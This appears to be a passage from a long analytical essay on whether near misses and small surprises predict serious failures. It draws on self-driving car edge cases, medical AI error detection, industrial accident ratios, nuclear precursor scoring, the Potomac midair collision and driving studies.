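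A company can tell which kind of tail it faces from the number of one-offs, but not from the total number of surprises, which is the same in both cases. In the heavy-tailed case, 990 one-offs in a billion miles give a Good–Turing estimate of one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure.

Nobody knows whether real roads are like the second case. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicles and fixing failures as they occur.

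His example also assumes that each fix eliminates only one type of surprise. If training a car on loose horses also taught it to avoid cows and deer, the company would progress faster. If each of the 1,000 fixes eliminated 50 types, half of the 100,000 would be gone and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles.

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixes won't carry over from one rare problem to another, because the problems differ in kind and the number of odd combinations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example that combines ordinary things. A car should stop for a pedestrian who is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay put until the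 worker turns the sign round.

Even the original problem may persist after a fix. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. But this is only one case, and his pessimism depends on how far a typical fix generalizes, which he doesn't measure.

Koopman also defines edge cases too broadly for early warning. He includes anything under-represented in the training data and any mistake not caused by faulty equipment. Edge cases defined this way can't be used to predict mistakes, because some can't be identified until the mistake has happened.

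### Spotting an edge case as it happens

The most direct check is to compare a car's surroundings with its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. For example, a car designed for Las Vegas may not handle snow, which occasionally falls there. Engineers can measure how often cars leave the domain and what share of these exits the cars detect. The second number is hard to get because people usually discover an undetected exit only when they investigate a failure.

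A car can also meet something unfamiliar within its design limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the design limits of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few pictures of the rare sign for the model to learn it.

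Out-of-distribution scores are meant to catch inputs like the rare sign by estimating how much each input differs from the training data. Some methods measure how far the model's internal representation of a picture is from those of the training pictures, while others use the model's uncertainty about which label to choose.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method measures whether an input is new. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A common distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped.

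A network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is new. The network may be unsure about a blurred picture of a cat even though cats are familiar, and it may confidently label a new object that resembles a known class. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a radiology model confidently labelled an apple-shaped patch on a synthetic X-ray as a prosthesis.

Engineers of self-driving cars also look for objects whose label keeps changing and for sensors that disagree. The car may still drive well when two sensors outvote a third, but frequent disagreements over the same kind of object suggest that the third sensor has a blind spot. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes on-board monitors for disagreements between perception models and for unfamiliar scenes. The first evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

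Robotaxi companies send some doubtful cases to remote assistants, who watch through the car's cameras. The software has to flag the right cases, but Koopman (2026) notes in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. The assistant also needs enough time and context to answer correctly. The paper describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a robotaxi sent an assistant a question about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. Although the software had flagged the right case, the car then broke the rule by driving past the bus, which had stopped with its red lights on and its stop signs out.

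### Whether the scores predict errors

Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to errors, but Hodge and colleagues found that some papers treat "out of distribution" as meaning "unsafe". Methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting errors, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). A hospital that wants warning of errors therefore needs scores that researchers have tested for detecting errors.

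*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital, using 303,768 decisions per model across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For positive findings, the models' confidence separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only about 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of one model's positive findings were wrong, and among the more confident half, 42.1 percent were still wrong.

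Confidence did better at detecting findings the models had missed, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84 for the same model. But the move to a new hospital caused failures that a search for unusual images wouldn't find. At Stanford, this model caught only 1 of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42 percent at the first hospital. It still tended to score patients with edema higher than those without, but the researchers' cut-off from the first hospital no longer suited the scores.

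Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which show which part of the X-ray influenced the model. Many people hope these will help doctors notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Adding a measure of whether the heatmap fell on the chest improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUROC. For one model, it made detection worse in Hanoi because the link between heatmaps and errors was reversed there. Hospitals should probably check a warning score from elsewhere on their own patients before adopting it.

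Other medical studies found somewhat stronger signals. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), confidence alone detected errors on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.74. This rose to 0.77 with a second score, based on how much the answer varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) tested a model on 300 patients from a separate study. The most uncertain 30 percent of records contained about 61 percent of the errors, so the model was three to four times as likely to be wrong on these records as on the rest. That would help a clinic decide which cases to review, but a clinic that reviewed only these records would miss about 39 percent of the errors.

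Testing how a model responds to small changes in its input may reveal some of the errors that its confidence doesn't. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) altered chest X-rays slightly and measured how much the model's response changed. For the X-rays where it changed most, the share of disease the model caught was 20 to 30 percentage points lower, even though its confidence was high.

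*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts car collisions up to three seconds ahead. The monitor combines signals from the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. When it was set to raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of safe moments, the share of dangerous moments it caught in simulated highway and city driving was 15.2 and 23.8 percentage points higher than for the best rival method.

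This supports the idea that the warning often comes from how several signals combine and not from any single score. But if the monitor went off as often in ordinary driving as it did during safe moments in the simulation, the alarm would be on for three minutes of every hour. Nearly all of these alarms would be false, because collisions are so rare on real roads.

### Surprises as evidence against a safety claim

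UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from UL (2023), uses surprises without requiring anyone to convert them into a number of crashes. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument consists of many smaller claims, such as "the two on-board computers almost never fail at the same time".

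A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one of these claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. A measurement without a threshold or a claim may still be useful, but it isn't a safety performance indicator.

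Suppose a self-driving car company's calculations assume that each of a car's two computers fails once a year, but one of them is failing every ten minutes. The other takes over each time, so passengers notice nothing and no crashes occur. Counting these failures shows that the assumption is wrong well before both computers fail together. Counting surprises works the same way. If the safety case claims that cars meet an object they can't classify no more than once in 10,000 miles, and they meet one every 500 miles, the claim is false even if no car has hit anything.

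Some violations can be detected only in data from a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a given kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident is little evidence of a violation. Even three incidents in the first 100 million kilometres would not be conclusive, because a fleet with exactly the allowed rate would have three or more about 8 percent of the time.

The standard doesn't let companies rely only on lagging indicators. But *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. For example, a company might count the objects its software labels with low confidence, and so miss every object the software confidently mislabels. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have its own indicator, and nobody can guarantee in advance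 that the chosen indicators will give enough warning.

UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing what the leading measurements predicted with the harm that followed, and adjusting the measurements accordingly. Ratiu and colleagues also propose counting the losses that the early warnings missed, meaning those that occurred when no indicator on the lower-level claims had crossed its threshold.

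## Near misses and accidents in factories, nuclear plants and aviation

Factories, mines, railways and airlines have recorded accidents far longer than AI companies have, so their records are a better test of whether small events warn of large ones. Safety engineers usually trace this idea to Herbert Heinrich, who in 1931 published a ratio of harmless accidents to serious ones.

### The accident triangle

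Heinrich worked with about 1,500 organisations, according to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. He concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. The accident triangle shows these numbers in layers, with the major injury on top.

Frank Bird later produced a version with four layers, in the ratio 600:30:10:1. He took the upper layers from companies' accident reports and the bottom one from interviews with workers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* labels the layers as 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses, 10 minor injuries and one major injury. Other accounts label the 600 as near misses and the 30 as damage to property. The number of near misses per major injury could therefore be 30 or 600, depending on the source.

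The counts behind Heinrich's ratio look doubtful. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives them as 1,666 fatal and major injuries and 48,334 minor injuries among 550,000 accidents. The injuries total exactly 50,000, leaving exactly 500,000 accidents without injury. Real counts are rarely so round, so someone may have calculated these from the ratio. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, cite the objection that nobody can verify or refute Heinrich's numbers because his original data are not available.

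Even a correct ratio would describe only the accidents it came from. Heinrich's figures imply that an accident has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, but that probability depends on the hazard. The sand casting paper applies the ratio to Chinese foundries, which had had one such explosion since 2001, and infers that there were also 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones. But exploding metal is much more likely to kill someone than a typical factory accident is, so there may have been far fewer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harm event, which matches Heinrich's figure and needs the same caution.

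The ratio of near misses to injuries also depends on what people have to report. For every year in which a mine had a death, the American mines that Yorio and Moore studied reported about 149 injuries that led to missed or restricted workdays, 71 lesser injuries and 33 near misses. Near misses were the smallest group because mines have to report an event that injures no one only if it is serious, such as an unplanned roof fall or explosion.

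### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

Heinrich also claimed that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes, which safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. This can be true even if the ratio of minor to major accidents varies. For example, trains might pass red signals for the same reasons whether or not they hit anything, while the share that crash depends on the amount of traffic. A fixed ratio could also hold between events with different causes, such as the falls and gas explosions in Hopkins's example.

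The railway evidence supports the view that near misses and accidents share causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed a signal at danger and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Yorio and Moore cite Wright and van der Schaaf's work on British railways, which found consistent causes across events of low and high severity. By contrast, they also cite Saloniemi and Oksanen, who found that the causes differed with severity.

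The Dutch study compared events of a single type, which probably made a match more likely. A match between broad categories, such as poor communication, would also be weaker evidence than a match between specific, fixable faults.

Bellamy (2015) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. After analysing 23,000 serious reportable incidents, she concluded that frequent minor incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. Near misses with forklift trucks, for example, can reveal the causes of forklift deaths but not of gas leaks.

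### Whether near misses predict deaths

Yorio and Moore tested whether near misses and injuries predict later deaths, using records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They compared the number of incidents at each mine in one year with whether anyone died there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Each extra near miss raised the odds of a death the following year by 8 percent, and each permanently disabling injury multiplied them by 6.6.

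Much of this reflects the size of the mines, because mines with more workers have more of every kind of incident. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other kinds of incident, the increase in the odds of a death fell to 2 percent for each near miss and 37 percent for each disabling injury. Less severe injuries no longer had a statistically significant effect. Doubling the hours worked raised the odds by about 70 percent, as much as 27 extra near misses would, and most mines don't have even one near miss in a typical year.

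Near misses look more useful in a simpler comparison. Mines that had a death had reported 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours worked the year before, compared with 0.18 at other mines. Some of this gap may come from the type of mine. Underground coal mines can have roof falls and gas explosions, which count as near misses when nobody is hurt. These mines are probably also deadlier than the sand and gravel pits that made up 46 percent of the sample. Yorio and Moore's model controlled for hours but not for the type of mine.

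Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total number of working days lost or restricted because of injuries. After controlling for hours, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that had none. The severity of injuries may therefore be a better warning than the number of incidents. But they chose the boundaries between groups after trying several on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the differences.

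*Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Each near miss raised the odds of a death the next year by 3 percent, after controlling for hours worked. The absolute change is very small, since a mine in this sample had roughly a 1 in 430 chance of a death in any year, and one more near miss would raise that to about 1 in 420. Disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the first study, no longer had a statistically significant effect. The two studies share seven years of data, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

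Yorio and colleagues then reversed the question and asked what happened after a death. The number of reported near misses rose by 67 percent the next year, with no statistically significant rise in any kind of injury. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries would probably have risen too. Yorio and colleagues think workers became more likely to report near misses. A jump in the count may therefore reflect better reporting rather than greater danger.

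In some industries, fewer reported incidents have been associated with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite studies that found this in construction and commercial aviation, and another that found higher death rates in American states with lower rates of non-fatal injury. One explanation is that pressure to report low numbers leads people to hide problems. Minor injuries are easier to hide than deaths, so a company or state that conceals them can report a low injury rate and still have a high death rate.

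### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

American companies often judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate. This is the number of recordable work-related injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about how many hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury or illness is generally recordable if it needs more than first aid.

Suppose the true rate at such a company stays at one injury a year. Each year, it has a 37 percent chance of recording no injuries and a 26 percent chance of recording two or more. Its managers could win a safety prize one year and face an inquiry the next, even though the risk to their workers has not changed.

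Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined 17 years of data covering trillions of working hours. They found that recordable injuries were almost entirely random and that the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) had no discernible association with deaths. According to the trade magazine ENR, they wrote that a meaningful rate would need at least 300 million hours of work. A company with 100 workers would need 1,500 years to reach that total. At one injury per 200,000 hours, it would by then have recorded about 1,500 injuries, enough to measure the rate to within about 5 percent.

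These results can be consistent with the weak link found in the mines. A mine's reportable near misses include roof falls and explosions, which can kill miners. Recordable injuries range from a stitched finger to a crushed leg, and most have little to do with the hazards that cause disasters.

The personal injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was a misleading measure of safety. It looked good while the refinery's process safety, meaning its control of fires, leaks and explosions, was getting worse. In March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it escaped, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people. The fires and leaks that Hopkins described were a much more relevant warning than the injury rate, and they were frequent enough to track.

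The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and concluded that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility’s risk for a catastrophic event" (quoted in Yorio and colleagues). It also advised regulators not to rely on injury data when choosing which sites to inspect. A refinery can lower its injury rate with better gloves and handrails without fixing a faulty level gauge.

### How nuclear regulators weight near misses

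Even if analysts choose the right kind of event, a plain count gives a minor fault the same weight as a narrow escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, set up in 1979. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. This is the precursor model's conditional probability of harm, calculated separately for each event.

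The analysts use a model of the plant that includes its safeguards and how often each one fails. They mark everything that failed during the event as failed and recalculate the chance of core damage. The other safeguards keep their usual failure rates in the calculation, even if they worked during the event, because they might not work next time.

Suppose a plant loses its main supply of cooling water. Its backup pumps fail 1 time in 1,000, and when they do, the operators fail to cool the reactor some other way 1 time in 100. If the backup pumps work, the event scores 1 in 100,000. If the pumps fail but the operators cool the reactor another way, the event scores 1 in 100, which is 1,000 times higher, even though nobody is hurt in either case.

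The programme classes an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. The scores let the regulator estimate risk without waiting for a meltdown, but their accuracy depends on the plant model. If the model treats linked failures as independent, the score will be too low.

An event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 shows why precursors are worth studying in this detail. The plant lost feedwater, which normally carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators saw a gauge showing a rising water level, wrongly concluded that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency supply. About 20 minutes after the trouble began, they realised what was happening and stopped the leak. The reactor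 had been running at only 9 percent power, and its fuel was unharmed.

In March 1979, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open again, and the operators again misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. This reactor had been running at 97 percent power, the leak continued for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

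After the near miss at Davis-Besse, an engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. They needed to know how that near miss had happened and what it would have led to at full power, and no rate of near misses would have given them that information.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses nuclear power and aviation as models for AI. He proposes that developers write a safety case covering threats to national security, then report any event that weakens one of its claims. These reports would catch precursors before anyone is hurt, but they wouldn't measure how much each one matters. Scoring AI incidents the way the nuclear programme scores its own would require a model of the safeguards around an AI system and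 a measured failure rate for each safeguard.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes years of close encounters before the crash.

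The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the river's east bank and crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum altitude was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter strayed over the river.

A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group and proposed moving the route away from the river. Members of the group told the NTSB that they raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no written record of the requests or any reply.

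Several separate systems recorded close encounters near the airport:

| Record | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airline programmes | 85 close calls between planes and helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and an industry data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls between planes and helicopters, March 2013 to March 2024 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the data-sharing programme |
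| Confidential reports to NASA | 33 close calls between planes and helicopters, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Radar-based risk alerts | 874 flagged encounters, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Radar flight tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet involving helicopters on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

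The largest count came from an analysis of radar data from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a commercial plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, equal to 1.6 percent of commercial flights to and from the airport. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, so using this stricter definition cuts the count by a factor of about 180. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that even after the crash, the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

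Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine. Pilots near the airport could agree to keep clear of another aircraft by sight, which let them fly closer than the usual rules allow. The radar data don't show when they had done so. There was also no standard measure of "too close" for comparing airports. The total alone therefore can't show how likely a collision was, or whether Reagan was more dangerous than other busy airports.

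The records were much better at showing where a collision might happen. Flight tracks showed encounters concentrated in several places, including the site of the crash. Controllers had used the FAA's radar-based alerts to identify the point where Route 4 crossed the runway 33 approach, and in 2022 they proposed marking it on the helicopter chart as one of three "hotspots". The FAA refused because its charting rules used that term only for places on the ground.

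One available measure made the airport look safer than average, but it left out the most dangerous part of the approach to runway 33. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Near Reagan, pilots received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. To avoid nuisance alarms, the system does not issue them to planes descending below 900 feet, and planes approaching runway 33 crossed Route 4 well below that height. The crew of the passenger jet heard only "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision.

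Helicopter crews knew even less, because most had no equipment to tell them that they had set off an alarm in an airliner, and the FAA had no established process for informing them. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered such alarms. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. Of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months up to the crash, 49 percent exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

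Several Army pilots also believed that staying at or below 200 feet would keep them a safe distance from landing planes. The FAA had not designed the route to provide that separation, and the route's chart contained no warning. One Army instructor had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met planes landing on runway 33 fewer than 10 times. Whenever he came close to their path, controllers told him to wait. The danger had "never even crossed his mind". The controllers' caution had prevented the near misses that might have corrected his belief.

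The FAA had access to most of the data but did not recognise the risk. Its reviewers classified none of the 874 radar alerts as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during the same period. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on their own judgement and mostly checked for rule violations. A helicopter could pass very close to a plane without breaking any rules. The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce a record of doing so for this chart.

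The airline, PSA, examined its pilots' reports and collision alarms, but it had no access to the FAA's radar data and found no increased risk of hitting a helicopter. The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved when one occurs. The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the crash and about 12 years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for the change.

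## Near-crashes, hard braking and crashes on the road

The records from Reagan airport contain thousands of close encounters but only one collision, which is too few to tell whether the two are correlated. Roads have many near-crashes and many crashes, so researchers can compare how often each happens.

### Three ways to measure a close call

Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles would crash if neither driver reacted. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for a dangerous encounter. The simplest version assumes that one vehicle is following another in a straight line. At junctions, researchers need a two-dimensional version that projects each vehicle's outline forward and finds when the outlines would overlap.

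Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a turning car clears a crossing 0.8 seconds before a cyclist reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Measuring it requires no guess about what either of them would have done next. But it can't be calculated until the cyclist arrives, so it can't trigger a warning during the same encounter.

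Hard braking means slowing down faster than a set limit. A car or phone can record it without detecting any other vehicle, so the data is easy to collect, but it doesn't show why the driver braked. The limit varies between studies. A study of New Jersey highways used about 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity), which a fairly ordinary stop at a traffic light could exceed. Google researchers used 3 metres per second squared, or about 0.3 g. A study of 100 cars around Washington used 0.6 g, or somewhat less if another vehicle was close ahead.

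### The two tests and the 100-Car study

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two tests for using near-crashes as a surrogate measure for crashes. The two should have the same or similar causes, and their numbers should be strongly associated across different settings.

They applied the tests to the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, run by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). Researchers fitted 100 cars with cameras, radar and motion sensors and recorded ordinary driving for about a year. The sensors flagged more than 110,000 moments, and staff watched the video of each. They found 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the limits of the vehicle to avoid a crash. Any contact counted as a crash, so 36 of the 69 were light bumps or tyre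 strikes, and the police had reports of only 12.

Guo and colleagues couldn't test directly whether crashes and near-crashes had the same causes, so they compared the contributing factors that staff had noted, such as drowsiness or an icy road. Crashes averaged 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. But crashes into the vehicle ahead averaged 2.93 factors, compared with 2.27 for near-crashes of the same type.

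The clearest difference was that drivers reacted in 95 percent of near-crashes but only 66 percent of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes that the researchers classified and in 5 of 14 crashes. Some of this gap exists because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive manoeuvre. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also reported that timely evasive action distinguished near-crashes from crashes.

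Guo and colleagues don't treat a driver's reaction as a risk factor, so they found no evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes. Leaving reactions out is reasonable for studying whether drowsiness is dangerous, but it is a bigger problem for forecasting crashes. If drivers start reacting less often, some near-crashes will become crashes, and the near-crash count may fall while the roads get more dangerous.

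On the frequency test, each extra near-crash that a driver had was associated with 23 percent more crashes. People who drive more probably have more of both, which may explain part of this. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes didn't differ significantly with the driver's age or sex, the lighting or the weather, but it did with traffic density, road layout and road surface. It varied even more with the type of conflict:

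| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash | Crashes reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 | 4 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 | 4 |
| Object in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Oncoming vehicle turning across the path | 2 | 27 | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| All types, including those not listed | 69 | 761 | 11 | 12 |

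Conflicts with vehicles ahead or in the next lane made up 65 percent of the near-crashes but only 23 percent of the crashes. A device that halved these near-crashes would cut total near-crashes by about a third, even if it did nothing about the other 77 percent of crashes. As in the precursor model, each type of conflict needs its own rate for converting near-crashes to crashes.

Guo and colleagues use a made-up example to show the problem that arises when the ratio varies. Suppose drivers were distracted in 10 of 15 crashes and in 50 of 150 ordinary moments of driving. The odds of distraction are 10 to 5 in crashes and 50 to 100 in ordinary driving, so the odds ratio is 4. With so few crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.35 to 11.79.

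Adding 45 near-crashes leaves the odds ratio at 4 if there are three for every crash, whether or not the driver was distracted. The combined odds are then 40 to 20, and the interval narrows to between 2.13 and 7.52. But if distracted drivers have only 1.5 near-crashes per crash, perhaps because they react too late, while attentive drivers have 6, the combined odds are 25 to 35. The odds ratio then drops to 1.43 and is no longer statistically significant, so adding the near-crashes obscures a real danger.

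Adding near-crashes had a milder effect in the real data. For each risk factor that Guo and colleagues tested this way, it made the estimate of the danger more precise but lower. They suggest treating such estimates as lower bounds. That works as long as the error is always downward, which a single study of 100 cars isn't enough to establish.

Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value statistics to the same data, with less reassuring results. They found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which the driver ran into the vehicle ahead, and concluded that the study's crashes of this type had little relevance for improving safety. Of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, 11 were too minor to report to the police, so a near-crash at motorway speed may be a better guide to deaths than a bump in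 a car park.

*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a much larger American driving study. It supports using near-crashes to study events of moderate and high severity, but leaves extreme crashes, for which people most need a substitute, to future research.

Near-crashes may also reveal more about how someone drives than about whether they will crash. In VTTI's *Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study*, drivers' scores for sensation seeking and traffic violations correlated at around 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Part of this drop is expected, because most drivers have no crashes in a given period and who does is largely a matter of chance.

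### Hard braking and ten years of crashes

Studies with cameras in every car are expensive. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, used data that Google already collects through Android Auto, its system for running phone apps on a car's screen. They measured how often drivers braked hard per mile on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, then compared these rates with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years.

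The study found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as crashes. This appears to compare one month of braking with a typical month of crashes, since the segments in the analysis averaged about ten crashes each over the decade. The advantage of braking data is therefore mostly speed, because a month of it covers roads that would take years to build up a crash record.

Li and colleagues then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. It estimates each segment's crash rate per mile driven while adjusting for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. Leaving those adjustments aside, the model has this form:

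crash rate = constant × (braking rate)^b

The exponent b is the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate. Li and colleagues estimated it as 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Doubling the braking rate multiplies the expected crash rate by 2^b, which gives the first row below:

| Braking rate compared with a similar segment | Expected crash rate, Virginia | Expected crash rate, California |
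|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17% higher | 1.4% higher |
| 10 times | 70% higher | 5% higher |
| 70 times | 166% higher | 9% higher |

These figures assume natural logarithms, but Li and colleagues don't state the base. With base 10, a doubling would mean about 7 percent in Virginia and 0.6 percent in California.

Both coefficients are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a tiny effect can be. In California, the braking rate adds very little once the model has accounted for the type of road. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the gap between the states. An agency in a third state couldn't use either coefficient with much confidence.

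*Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) illustrates the method with a merge between Highways 101 and 880 in California. The merge had about 70 times the average hard-braking rate for the state's freeways and a crash roughly every six weeks for a decade. Hard braking was a correct sign of danger here, but an engineer could have guessed the danger from a map. The California coefficient for hard braking implies only 9 percent more crashes at 70 times the average braking rate, whereas a ramp multiplies the expected crash rate by about 3.5.

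A lack of hard braking can also be misleading. Road segments with none had slightly higher crash rates than segments with the lowest measurable rates of hard braking. Li and colleagues attribute this to traffic so light that nobody braked hard during the period they observed.

The study's biggest limitation is that its braking data come from September 2025, after most of the crashes had already happened. It shows that dangerous places have more hard braking, but not that hard braking can forecast crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch limits their result to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. A proper test of forecasting would rank roads by their braking in one month and count the crashes over the following year. The braking ranking would also have to beat one based on old crash records, which agencies already have for busy roads.

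*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* comes closer, because its data on braking and crashes cover the same six months of 2024. It matched about 45,000 crashes to one-mile stretches of New Jersey interstate and found that each extra harsh braking event was associated with about 1 percent more crashes. This still isn't a forecast, and crashes may cause some of the braking, since drivers brake hard when they come upon the queue behind a crash.

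### Forecasts checked against crash records

Extreme value methods extrapolate from the pattern of close calls to the point of contact. They predict a number of crashes, which is a stronger claim than a correlation and one that anyone with crash records can check. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that these methods also don't need a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. They therefore avoid one of the problems in the 100-Car data.

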